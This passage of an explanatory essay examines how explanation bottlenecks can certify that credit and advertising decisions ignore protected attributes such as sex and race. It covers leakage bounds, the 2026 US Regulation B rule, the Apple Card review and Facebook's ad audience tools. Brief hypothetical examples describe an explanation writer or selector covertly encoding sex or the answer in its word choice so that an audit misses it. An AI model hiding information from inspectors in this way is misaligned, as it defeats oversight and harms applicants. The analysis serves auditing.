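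The distance also measures how well anyone could guess an applicant's group from the explanation. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that the best possible guesser's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, is ½ + ½ TV. If that accuracy is 60%, the gap can be at most 20 points.

### Why "almost no leakage" is a weak promise

Suppose that half the applicants are women, and that the explanation says "steady employment" for 75% of women and 25% of men, and "stable employment" for everyone else. The choice of word carries 1 − h(0.25) ≈ 0.19 bits about sex, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. This is less than a fifth of the 1-bit maximum. Yet a predictor that approves only applicants whose explanation says "steady" approves 75% of women and 25% of men, a gap of 50 percentage points.

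*Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (2015) supplies the general relation. For a balanced attribute with two values, it amounts to

I(A; E) ≥ 1 − h((1 − TV)/2)

and a feature with two values reaches the limit exactly. The table works out some cases.

| How often the feature matches the attribute | Information carried | Largest possible gap in approval rates |
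|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 100 points |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 80 points |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 50 points |
| 56% | 0.01 bits | about 12 points |
| 50.5% | 0.00007 bits | 1 point |

For small leaks, the largest possible gap grows with the square root of the leaked information, so cutting leakage a hundredfold cuts that gap only tenfold. A certificate that has to hold against a dishonest bank must cover this worst case, even though training a predictor only to forecast repayment would not reward it for responding to "steady" unless the word improved its forecasts. A bank that reports leakage in bits should therefore convert the figure into the largest gap it allows, in points, before anyone judges it small.

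Even a short explanation can reveal forbidden information. Sex, recorded as one of two values, takes only one bit, which a choice between two words can convey. The scores that accompany a short answer can carry much more. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed photographs to models that handle both images and text and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. They then trained simple classifiers to recover facts the question had not asked about, using the scores by which the model ranks possible next words. With the model Qwen3-VL-8B, classifiers given only the two main scores, for "yes" and "no", did no better than chance at detecting whether the picture contained a person. Accuracy was 73% with about 70 scores and 92% with a few hundred, close to the 94% available from the model's internal state. When the researchers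 hid all but the top 20 scores for each question, as many commercial services do, accuracy fell to between 52% and 58%. The experiment measures what a reader could extract, which may be more than any actual predictor would use. Still, a one-word explanation is a narrow bottleneck only if the scores are not passed on with it.

### One half in the wiring, the other in the data

A certificate based on the inequality combines an architectural claim that only E reached the predictor with an empirical claim that E carries little or no information about A.

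An engineer can check the architectural half by tracing the predictor's inputs. This requires no data about applicants and no understanding of how either component works, and the result holds for every future applicant until somebody changes the system. The engineer must also confirm that the explanation reaches the predictor only as words. Jain and colleagues warn that modern language models represent each word by numbers that may encode information from any other word in the document. If the explanation writer passed on those numbers instead, the ones for "missed payments" could carry information from anywhere in the file.

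The check must also exclude inputs that look harmless. If an explanation writer follows the coin rule and reports A exclusive-or a fair toss, a predictor that also receives the toss can work out A with certainty. A checker who allows the toss because it is unrelated to sex would therefore void the guarantee.

Establishing the empirical half requires a sample of explanations with each applicant's sex recorded, because a system's diagram doesn't show whether its explanations reveal sex. Two banks could install systems with identical diagrams, while the explanation writer at only one of them signals sex through its wording. Even with identical explanation writers, leakage depends on who applies. The phrase "debt high relative to income" reveals something about sex only if it fits men and women at different rates. The result therefore holds only for applicants who resemble the sample.

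Reading a single explanation does not establish it either. If the explanation writer mentions missed payments more readily for women, even leaving them out suggests that the person is a man, and an inspector can detect this pattern only by comparing many files.

The comparison can fail completely when explanations are free text. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, consider encoders that give each distinct input a different representation. They prove that for any such encoder there is a population in which a predictor could produce a gap of 100 points while every auditor working from a finite sample measures a gap of zero. Roughly, if no explanation ever occurs twice, the auditor may learn nothing about the next one from those in the sample. They also show that adding random noise to a numerical representation makes certification possible, with an error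 that shrinks as the sample grows. A bank could add noise to a list of scores, but it is hard to see how it could add noise to a sentence and keep it readable.

Jovanović and colleagues restrict the explanation instead. Their encoder assigns each person to one of a fixed number of cells, such as people over 24 with a degree and a job in management, business or science. An auditor counts how many members of each group fall into each cell, allows for sampling error, and computes an upper limit on the gap for any predictor that uses only the cells. On a set of health records, with age as the protected attribute, one encoder had a measured gap of 26.2 points and a certified limit of 39.1 points at 95% confidence. The researchers trained 24 more classifiers on the same cells, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed under the limit. The limit can be loose, though, and on another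 task with these records it was 73 points when the measured gap was at most 20. A bank could apply the same method by drawing its explanations from a fixed menu of reasons, but the explanations would then give less information about each applicant.

Another approach is to train an adversary to guess the attribute from the representation. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves that the score of the best possible adversary limits the gap of every classifier that uses the representation. A weaker adversary's failure proves much less. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains the sender's plans but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Similarly, an inspector who is less capable than the predictor may miss information that the predictor can use. Luo, Wang and colleagues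 (2025) argue in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* that earlier estimates of the worst gap can be too low on new data. Their method lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level, and returns no model when it cannot meet them. But its guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which they approximate by training one. Counting cells does not need this assumption, so it gives a stronger certificate when the menu is short enough.

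### Redacting before or inspecting afterwards

The same algebra separates redaction from inspection. Divide the woman's file into the entry for sex, A, and everything else, R. If the bank deletes A before the explanation writer sees the file, the chain becomes A → R → E → Y, and so

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; E) ≤ I(A; R)

If the explanation writer sees the whole file, the chain rule gives only

I(A; E) ≤ I(A; R) + I(A; E | R)

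The first term on the right is the information that proxies in the rest of the file reveal. The second is what the explanation adds, which can come only from access to the entry itself. Redaction leaves the first term unchanged but makes the second zero for every explanation writer, honest or not, and this requires no data. Gupta and colleagues rely on the same step when they note that a representation computed from the features and independent noise holds no more information about the attribute once the features are known.

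How much redaction helps depends on the proxies. Suppose R consists only of the neighbourhood from the earlier example, which matches the applicant's group 90% of the time. With redaction, the explanation can carry up to 0.53 bits about the group, enough for a gap of 80 points. Without redaction, it can carry the full bit, enough for a gap of 100. Redaction can help much more with a withheld document. If nothing else in the input is statistically related to the document, I(A; R) is zero, and redaction alone makes the answer independent of the document. An email in the file that quotes the document would remove this guarantee.

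Inspection estimates all of I(A; E), including what comes through proxies, so it can catch an explanation writer that turns neighbourhoods into a code for race. Redaction cannot catch this, but it does rule out an explanation writer that follows the coin rule with a private toss, which would pass any inspection. Redaction therefore certifies that the entry had no direct effect for any applicant, while inspection certifies at most that the explanations and the attribute are statistically independent.

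When redaction is impossible, the bank can rerun the explanation writer with the entry reversed and the same random draws. If the explanation is word for word the same, the answer must be the same too, and nobody has to examine the predictor. This result holds only for the file that was tested.

### Whether negative claims are easier to support

Bottlenecks arguably suit exclusion claims better than claims about reasoning because only claims about reasoning depend on how the predictor uses the words. The inequality holds however the predictor uses them, so if the explanations have no statistical connection with sex, even a private code between the explanation writer and the predictor cannot convey information about it. But a bank's claim that it refused the woman because of missed payments is true only if the predictor treated "missed payments" as a fact about her payments and not, say, as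 an agreed signal for rejection.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, criticize text classifiers in which a selector picks some of the words and a predictor decides from those words alone. They accept that the predictor has no other input, but argue that this does not guarantee that the selected words show what people take them to show. They list six claims that a reader might reasonably infer, for example that the words support the decision, are sufficient for it, or include all the information behind it. They argue that the design guarantees none of the six when both components have learned the task. The selector may encode the answer in its choice of words, or it may determine an answer first and then select whatever words will lead the predictor to it.

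Their remedy is to let the predictor decide from the full text, and only then to look for words that would lead it to the same decision on their own. Those words are real evidence for the decision, so the positive claim is sound. But because the decision is now based on the whole document, the system can no longer support any claim that the unselected words played no part.

The same criticism also damages exclusion claims. In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's invented examples, a film review calls a history of Iran interesting and regrets only that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative and passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which returns "negative". The predictor never received "Iran", so the architectural half of the certificate holds, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have reversed the verdict.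 An auditor could still discover the problem by comparing the explanations for reviews with and without "Iran". This doesn't require knowing how the predictor uses "disappointed", which the auditor would need to know to check the claim that disappointment was the reason.

A serious argument on the other side is that an exclusion claim covers every route by which the information could have reached the decision, so one missed route refutes it. To confirm by trial that sex has no direct effect, the bank would have to switch that entry under every combination of the other entries. With 30 other yes-or-no entries, that makes more than a billion pairs of files. To show that missed payments had an influence, the bank needs only one file in which deleting them turns a rejection into an approval. The same imbalance appears in Tschantz and colleagues' result that outside testers can find evidence of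 use but cannot prove non-use.

This argument is correct about influence, but a claim about reasoning says more. "Missed payments affected this decision" is the denial of an exclusion claim, and it is easier to support because one instance of influence is enough, while exclusion requires ruling out every instance. When the bank's letter gives missed payments as the reason, it implies an exclusion claim about everything it leaves out. It also implies that the predictor understands the words as she does and would treat missed payments the same way in the next file. Exclusion is therefore harder to establish than influence and easier than reasoning. The bottleneck helps by forcing every route into the predictor through E, so nobody has to search the predictor itself, but it does not restrict the routes into E.

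The advantage shrinks when the forbidden attribute is correlated with legitimate reasons. Where men and women earn different amounts, an honest explanation that cites income must carry some information about sex, so the bank cannot truthfully certify that it carries none. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* shows that removing this information limits how accurate the predictor can be. If 80% of one group would repay and 60% of the other, and both groups receive the same explanations in the same proportions, the predictor must approve equal shares of each. Its error rates in the two groups then add up to at least 20 percentage points. A bank that keeps income in its explanations can still certify that it redacted the sex entry, or put an upper limit on the gap, but neither shows that its decisions reveal nothing about sex.

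## United States credit law after July 2026: liability for use and for intended proxies

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it in 1976 to race, age and other characteristics. Until July 2026, a lender could break this law without knowing any applicant's sex or race. If a neutral-looking practice led it to reject women more often than men, it had to justify the practice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this form of liability from Regulation B, which implements the Act, in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July.

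Disparate treatment means intentionally treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a practice has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, whatever the lender intended. Regulation B used to apply an "effects test" for disparate impact. Under the old official comment 6(a)-2, such a practice could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. The new comment permits neutral criteria except to the extent that they stand in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them to favour or disfavour people because of it.

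### What a lender still may not use

The rule leaves the restrictions on inputs in place, and they vary in strength. A statistically sound scoring system may include age, provided it does not count an elderly applicant's age against her, but no other protected characteristic may be a variable. A lender may ask about marital status to establish its legal rights and remedies, but not to discriminate in judging creditworthiness. It also may not evaluate applicants using information that Regulation B bars it from collecting or allows it to use only to test its own compliance.

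The regulation has no separate provision for AI models. In an official comment that it kept, the CFPB states that credit scoring systems generally treat all applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment, which could arise where a lender combines a score with individual discretion. This is plausible for a scorecard with a dozen fixed variables, but less obvious for an explanation writer that receives the whole file and has learned to write "steady employment" for women and "stable employment" for men. Sex would then effectively be a variable, although nobody had put it there. The comment does not settle whether that breaks the ban, so a bank that redacts the sex entry before the explanation writer receives the file is in a safer legal position than one that only inspects the explanations.

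### From unequal outcomes to intention

Under the effects test, a complainant could point to unequal approval rates, and the lender then had to defend the practice behind them. Approval rates now matter only as evidence of intentional discrimination. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), a Department of Justice opinion of 12 June, states that unequal results may sometimes suggest intentional discrimination, but that only the intentional discrimination creates liability. How much the figures can prove is uncertain. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish disparate treatment, but it declined, saying that courts were better placed to judge.

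A complainant therefore has to show that the lender used the characteristic itself or intentionally used a proxy for it. Code and input records can help show that the lender used the characteristic. Evidence of intent is more likely to come from emails, meeting minutes, design documents, or a policy that the lender applied to only some applicants. Supporters of the rule think courts can judge intent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces ECOA, announced in August 2026 that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims but continue to bring disparate-treatment claims. The FTC argues in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* that a lender cannot escape liability by inventing neutral excuses, because federal judges have decades of experience in detecting them.

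Many commenters on the draft rule said that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when an AI-driven model makes the credit decision. The CFPB answered that neutral policies can still violate the law if they are proxies or pretexts. It also said that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that would expand access to credit, and that if some harmful neutral policies now escape liability, Congress chose that result.

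Suppose that several banks run the neighbourhood rule, which approves applicants from one of two segregated neighbourhoods:

- Bank A chose neighbourhood because its managers wanted fewer borrowers of one race.
- Bank B trained a model to predict repayment, and the model settled on neighbourhood without anyone noticing the connection with race.
- Bank C did the same as Bank B, then discovered the connection in an audit and kept the model because it was profitable.

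Although the three programs are identical, Bank A has broken the law under the new comment and Bank B has not. Bank B did not have the intention that the comment requires, so no evidence could prove it, although the commenters described the difficulty as one of proof. The CFPB's reply about proxies and pretexts covers only banks like A.

Bank C is the hard case. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case that the FTC cites on hidden motives, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Bank C would probably escape liability under that test. A complainant might respond by citing the CFPB's remark, made while explaining the Act's provision on punitive damages, that even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behaviour. It is uncertain whether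 a court would apply that remark to proxies.

Bank C's audit also exposed it to a legal risk that Bank B avoided by not auditing. Such audits are already difficult because lenders often have no record of applicants' race. A common method estimates race from surnames and addresses, and the FTC repeats criticism that this produces high error rates for racial minorities. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may go on using such estimates to check their own compliance. The CFPB added nothing to the rule, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. A lender that uses these estimates to measure how much its explanations reveal about race therefore has no express assurance that it may do so.

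### How the standard compares with the formal definitions

The ban on using protected characteristics as variables is close to the definition of no direct effect. If a lender can show that changing only the sex entry would leave the decision unchanged for every possible file, it has nearly proved that it did not use sex. Noninterference is the same test when sex is the only secret input. Either would catch the coin rule, which the effects test would have missed because the two groups' approval rates are equal. For age, the definition is stricter than the law, which allows a score to favour the elderly.

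Counterfactual fairness fits poorly with United States credit law. The counterfactually fair insurance price described earlier needs the customer's race as an input. A lender that built a credit score this way would be using a prohibited variable, even though the aim was to remove the influence of race. The CFPB's general argument also weighs against such corrections, because the agency objects to disparate-impact liability partly on the grounds that it may lead lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies.

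Among the informational definitions, independence resembles the effects test. Conditional independence resembles it more closely, because a business need works like a list of features that may account for a difference between groups. The CFPB no longer treats either idea as grounds for liability under ECOA. Guardedness has no counterpart in the rule, because liability does not depend on who could extract the characteristic from the lender's data.

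Path-specific definitions best fit the clause on proxies, because they require somebody to choose which routes from the characteristic to the decision are forbidden. In the fairness literature, that choice is usually made by feature, so neighbourhood is either acceptable or not. Under the new comment, the choice depends on why a particular lender adopted the feature. The clause can therefore also apply to a lender that puts excessive weight on a permitted route in order to turn away one racial group, which path-specific definitions miss.

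The condition of no direct effect is the closest overall match to the legal standard, and it is the part of the standard that a lender can hope to prove from the model alone. Intention is not a property of the model. All three banks' models use proxies, and only the history of how each bank designed its model distinguishes them.

An explanation bottleneck could make that history easier to check. If the bank draws its explanations from a fixed menu of reasons, it can record, before anyone applies, why it put each reason on the menu. A court could compare that dated record with the bank's emails, though the record would not prove an honest motive. The bank could not keep such a record for an explanation writer that composes its own sentences, because nobody would have chosen the criteria one by one.

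### The argument over the statute

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, and most opposed the change. The CFPB bases the change on the wording of ECOA. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the actor's state of mind, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act meets this test because it forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home on racial grounds. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" a characteristic, and the CFPB argues that this phrase does not refer to consequences.

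Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate committee report, which stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The Federal Reserve relied on such reports when it wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977. Opponents also noted that the Act makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that committee reports cannot outweigh the Act's text, and that the damages provision may simply distinguish degrees of intention.

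The 2015 decision also gives the opponents a strong argument. In it, the Supreme Court applied disparate-impact liability to a section of the Fair Housing Act on real-estate transactions that does not mention effects. The CFPB attributes this to a neighbouring exemption for appraisers, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and argues that ECOA has no such exemption. This distinction is reasonable, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on ECOA itself. The agencies also disagree about the lower-court precedents. The CFPB lists two federal appeals courts that accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, one of them in a decision that the Supreme Court later vacated, while the FTC asserts that no appeals court has accepted such claims. In its guide *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026),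 the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

### What New York accepted in the Apple Card case

The Apple Card investigation, which ended in March 2021, shows what kind of evidence has satisfied a regulator. According to Crowdfund Insider's *New York State Department of Financial Services Determines Apple Goldman Sachs Did Not Violate Fair Lending Law* (2021), the New York regulator reviewed several thousand pages of records and written responses from Apple and Goldman Sachs, interviewed witnesses and applicants, and analysed the underwriting data. *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* describes two separate reviews, one checking the card's policies for any sign that the bank had intentionally judged applicants by sex, and the other testing whether credit decisions had produced unequal outcomes. The regulator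 found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had fared comparably.

That comparison is a form of conditional independence in which credit characteristics are allowed to account for a difference. It would not expose a proxy among those characteristics. If women had thinner credit records because household accounts were in their husbands' names, comparing people with equally thin records would not reveal this. The search for deliberate use is limited by what the bank wrote down and what witnesses chose to tell. Together, the comparison and the search make a reasonable case that the bank did not use sex, but they fall well short of proof. The regulator said only that its investigation "did not produce evidence of unlawful discrimination".

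Under the CFPB's reading of ECOA, a discrimination case would now depend mainly on the search for deliberate use, with the comparison of outcomes as supporting evidence. An applicant could hardly have carried out either review herself, since the regulator had access to internal records and took 16 months. The regulator cleared the bank of discrimination, but Banking Dive reported that the regulator also found poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, which had undermined consumers' trust in the fairness of the decisions.

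### Other laws and the challenges in court

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact, so mortgage lenders can still be liable for unequal outcomes. The federal housing department has left the courts to interpret that liability, according to Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind*. Some state credit discrimination laws also cover disparate impact. The CFPB expects these federal and state laws to limit the effect of its rule. A bank that uses one model for both mortgages and credit cards may therefore have to justify a gap in mortgage approval rates under federal law, while the same gap in card approval rates would matter only under state law or as evidence of intent.

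Opponents have challenged the rule in at least two federal courts. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports a suit filed in Washington, D.C., on 27 May, which alleges that the CFPB acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority and did not follow the required procedures. Two of the four plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies with a commercial interest in fair-lending analysis. BLDS provides statistical analysis to financial institutions and others, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026).

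On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in Massachusetts to stop the changes, including the removal of disparate-impact liability. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, quotes a lawyer on the plaintiffs' side who argues that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in new and disguised forms, in AI-enhanced financial products. The CFPB expects lenders to save money by doing less statistical testing and spending less on documenting business needs and evaluating alternative lending strategies. If a court restored disparate-impact liability, a lender that had made those savings would lack the records it needed to defend its model.

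## Facebook's advertising audiences built without demographic inputs

Between 2019 and 2022, Facebook offered two versions of an advertising tool, one of which excluded users' age, gender and several other personal details. In *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) used the two versions as a natural experiment on redaction. The comparison shows the effect of removing inputs alone, because Facebook put no explanation bottleneck between the remaining data and the result.

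The original tool, Lookalike Audiences, starts from a source list that an advertiser uploads, such as its customers or staff. Facebook matches the list to user accounts, and an algorithm then selects other users who share "common qualities" with the people on it. Facebook's documentation gave demographic information and interests as examples of these qualities, but did not list them all. In the United States, the smallest audience is 1% of users, or about 2.3 million people.

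In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents hide housing ads from protected groups. The parties settled in March 2019. As Zang reports in *How Facebook’s Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, Facebook agreed that advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could no longer target people by age, gender, race or zip code. Special Ad Audiences replaced Lookalike Audiences for these advertisers. The new tool worked in the same way, except that its algorithm did not consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, interests or zip code. Facebook does not ask users for their race, but the change removed two likely proxies for it, zip code and interests.

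### How the researchers compared the tools

Sapiezynski and colleagues ran their ads between October and December 2019, after the deadline for the change. They built source lists from public voter records, which state each voter's age and gender and, in North Carolina, race. For gender, they made seven lists of 10,000 New York voters, with the share of men ranging from 0% to 100%. They turned each list into both a Lookalike and a Special Ad audience and showed both audiences the same ad for Google's search page. They then used Facebook's reports to determine the gender and age of the people reached. The ad had to be neutral because Facebook automatically detects ads for housing, jobs and credit, which could not use the Lookalike tool.

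Facebook does not report the race of the people an ad reaches, so the researchers estimated it without running any ads. Facebook tells advertisers how many people they could reach each day, and lets them exclude one audience from another. In one example, a reference list of white voters had a daily reach of 81,000 and a Lookalike audience had a reach of 397,000. Excluding the list from the Lookalike audience cut its reach to 360,000, so 37,000 people were in both, or about 46% of the reachable white voters on the list. The researchers then repeated the calculation with a list of Black voters and compared the two percentages.

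### What changed and what did not

When the source list was all women, the people shown the ads were 96.1% women with the Lookalike audience and 91.2% women with the Special Ad audience, which is built without gender and seven other inputs. When the list was all men, they were over 99% men and over 95% men, respectively. Switching the list from all women to all men therefore raised the share of men by about 95 percentage points with the Lookalike audience and about 86 points with the Special Ad audience, so removing the eight inputs left roughly nine-tenths of the effect.

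Age followed the same pattern. The researchers made six lists, each from a single age bracket, and both tools reached people of about the same age as those on the list. The tools differed most for voters aged 65 and over, where the Special Ad audience was up to six years younger on average than the Lookalike audience.

The results for race and political affiliation show what share of each reference list the audiences contained.

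| Source list | Tool | Share of first reference list | Share of second reference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% of Black voters | 16.0% of white voters |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% of Black voters | 12.3% of white voters |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% of Black voters | 42.0% of white voters |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% of Black voters | 35.8% of white voters |
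| Democrats | Lookalike | 51.6% of Democrats | 31.8% of Republicans |
| Democrats | Special Ad | 42.2% of Democrats | 25.8% of Republicans |
| Republicans | Lookalike | 28.1% of Democrats | 50.0% of Republicans |
| Republicans | Special Ad | 25.0% of Democrats | 47.0% of Republicans |

When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the race test with other random source lists, the two tools were equally skewed for white lists, and the redacted tool was slightly more skewed for Black ones. These figures cover only the North Carolina voters in each audience. Most members probably lived elsewhere, so they call the result suggestive for the audiences as a whole. Zang used the same method in January 2020 and January 2021 and also found that Special Ad audiences built from Black or white voters favoured voters of the same race. By 2021, however, audiences built from Asian voters no longer clearly favoured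 Asians.

The researchers also simulated an employer who wants applicants similar to its current staff and trusts the redacted tool to avoid discrimination. They used Facebook as the employer and generated about 12 million possible staff email addresses by putting every combination of two to five letters before "@fb.com". Facebook matched 11,000 of these to accounts. Men made up 88% of the people reached by a job ad sent to the resulting Special Ad audience, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the people reached, compared with 15% for the random audience. Facebook reported at the time that 63% of its employees were men, so the audience was more male than the workforce it was meant to resemble. This was a single experiment with one employer, and the researchers do not claim that others would see a skew of the same size.

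Part of the skew in who sees an ad arises after the audience is built, when a separate algorithm chooses which members see it. When the researchers ran ads to a Special Ad audience built from random users, the people who saw an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66% men, and those who saw one for supermarket jobs were 28% men. This step is unlikely to explain the main result, since the same ad was run with both tools and the skew followed the source list. However, a certificate for the audience tool would not have covered this step, even if the certificate were perfect.

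### How the remaining data replaced the missing entries

Sapiezynski and colleagues attribute such results to redundant encoding: the remaining features together contain the removed information, even if no single feature reveals much of it. Suppose that each of a user's habits, such as following a certain page, matches their gender 55% of the time. One habit carries less than a hundredth of a bit about gender and would pass most searches for proxies. But if the habits are otherwise unrelated, a majority vote of 101 of them identifies gender correctly about 84% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 does so more than 99.9% of the time. Real habits overlap, so reaching the same accuracy would take more of them, but large advertising systems may use thousands or even millions of features.

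Facebook had plenty of data that could stand in for demographic inputs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2022), a complaint about housing ads, lists membership in groups such as "Single Black Mothers", activity on other websites, visits to shops, information about friends, and the skin tone and hair that users choose for their cartoon avatars. The complaint describes the data behind Facebook's advertising system in general, so it does not establish which of these the Special Ad tool used.

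The source list also led the algorithm to reconstruct gender. If everybody on the list is a woman and the list is otherwise random, the features that distinguish its members from other users are the ones that correlate with gender. An algorithm that looks for similar people will give weight to those features even without a gender entry. Similarly, the past decisions of the loan clerks described earlier taught a race-blind model to discriminate through zip code. Deleting entries from users' profiles did not remove the information in the advertiser's choice of list.

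Zang's study further supports this explanation. The racial skew of both Lookalike and Special Ad audiences grew when the source list consisted of people with racially typical names or people from racially concentrated zip codes. Since the Special Ad algorithm did not consider zip code, it must have picked up other things that these people have in common. Neither study had access to the algorithm's inner workings, so redundant encoding remains an inference, though a well-supported one.

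After redaction, the tool's decisions can still reveal as much about gender as the remaining data do. So much data remains that this may be close to the full bit, in which case redaction sets no practical limit. An explanation bottleneck would at least have given auditors a set of explanations to test for information about gender.

### The claim that held and the claim that failed

Sapiezynski and colleagues say they do not believe Facebook implemented the tool incorrectly or broke the settlement. If they are right, the claim about inputs was true, the gender entry had no direct effect on whom the tool selected, and the tool satisfied noninterference with the removed entries as the secret inputs.

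Both audiences were far from independent of gender. If Facebook has equal numbers of men and women, and the people reached resemble the whole audience, a woman was about 25 times as likely as a man to be in the Lookalike audience built from the all-female list, and about 10 times as likely to be in the Special Ad audience. Gender probably had a large total effect too, but that depends on how much gender influences what people do online, which the experiment did not test.

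These ratios also show a weakness in measuring leakage by the gap between groups. The Special Ad tool's audience contains only 1% of users, so the tool would have selected about 1.8% of women and 0.2% of men, a gap of less than 2 percentage points. On average, its decisions would contain less than 0.01 bits of information about gender. Both figures look harmless, although nine out of ten people who saw the ad were women. When a decision-maker offers something to very few people, a certificate should therefore report the ratio between the groups' chances as well as the gap.

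Whether Facebook kept its promise depends partly on which kind of fairness someone wants. The settlement required removing inputs, which is a form of procedural fairness, or fairness in how a decision is made. The tool did very little for advertisers who wanted to avoid unequal outcomes. Sapiezynski and colleagues warn that such advertisers could break anti-discrimination law while believing that the tool kept them compliant.

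Even the claim about inputs was not a certificate, because nobody outside Facebook could check it. In June 2022 the Justice Department alleged that the modified tool still built audiences for housing ads partly on protected characteristics, including sex. The allegation could describe a model that was given users' sex or one that inferred it from other data. The parties settled within a week, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. Outside tests could not have shown which kind of model Facebook used, since both could produce the same audiences.

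### What replaced the tool

According to the case summary in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Facebook's parent company, Meta, stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads under the 2022 settlement. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced the launch of the other main remedy, a Variance Reduction System for housing ads. The Justice Department said in January 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

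The new system is meant to control outcomes instead of inputs. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that it compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. For each group, it calculates the share of all recent ad views among eligible users and the share of this ad's views. The variance is the total variation distance between the two sets of shares. If women account for 50% of eligible views but 60% of the ad's views, the variance is 10%. The system then raises or lowers Meta's bids on the advertiser's behalf in the auction for each user's attention.

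Meta therefore needs the information that the earlier tool excluded. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code. The component that adjusts the bids receives only a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance figures, not the user's gender or race. To move an ad towards an under-served group, it presumably has to respond to traces of gender or race in that summary, the same kind of redundant encoding that made the earlier remedy fail.

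The settlement sets targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports these results for ads with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024:

| Characteristic | Variance allowed | Target share of ads | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
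| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, the independent reviewer, obtained the same percentages as Meta, but it calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the confidence threshold for assigning someone a race. It accepted Meta's 50% threshold as standard practice.

Imana and colleagues checked the system more independently by running 36 pairs of identical ads, one with the system and one without. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was always above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. This is good evidence that the system does what the settlement requires for housing ads. But ads run with the system reached about 10% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost advertisers about 12% more. Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job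 and credit ads, where the researchers found much less improvement. When they labelled a hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its racial variance stayed above 10%.

The targets also allow unequal access. They count views, not people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfect balance. They also give small and large campaigns equal weight, so Meta could meet them while leaving out the campaigns that most people see. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system covers only race and gender, not characteristics such as disability or national origin.

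The system also measures variance against the eligible audience. If an advertiser could still start with a Special Ad audience that was 91% women, and the ad was shown to women 91% of the time, the variance would be about zero. The new measure would not have detected the skew that Sapiezynski and colleagues found, so the settlement had to end the tool itself for housing ads.

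## Text classifiers that decide from selected words

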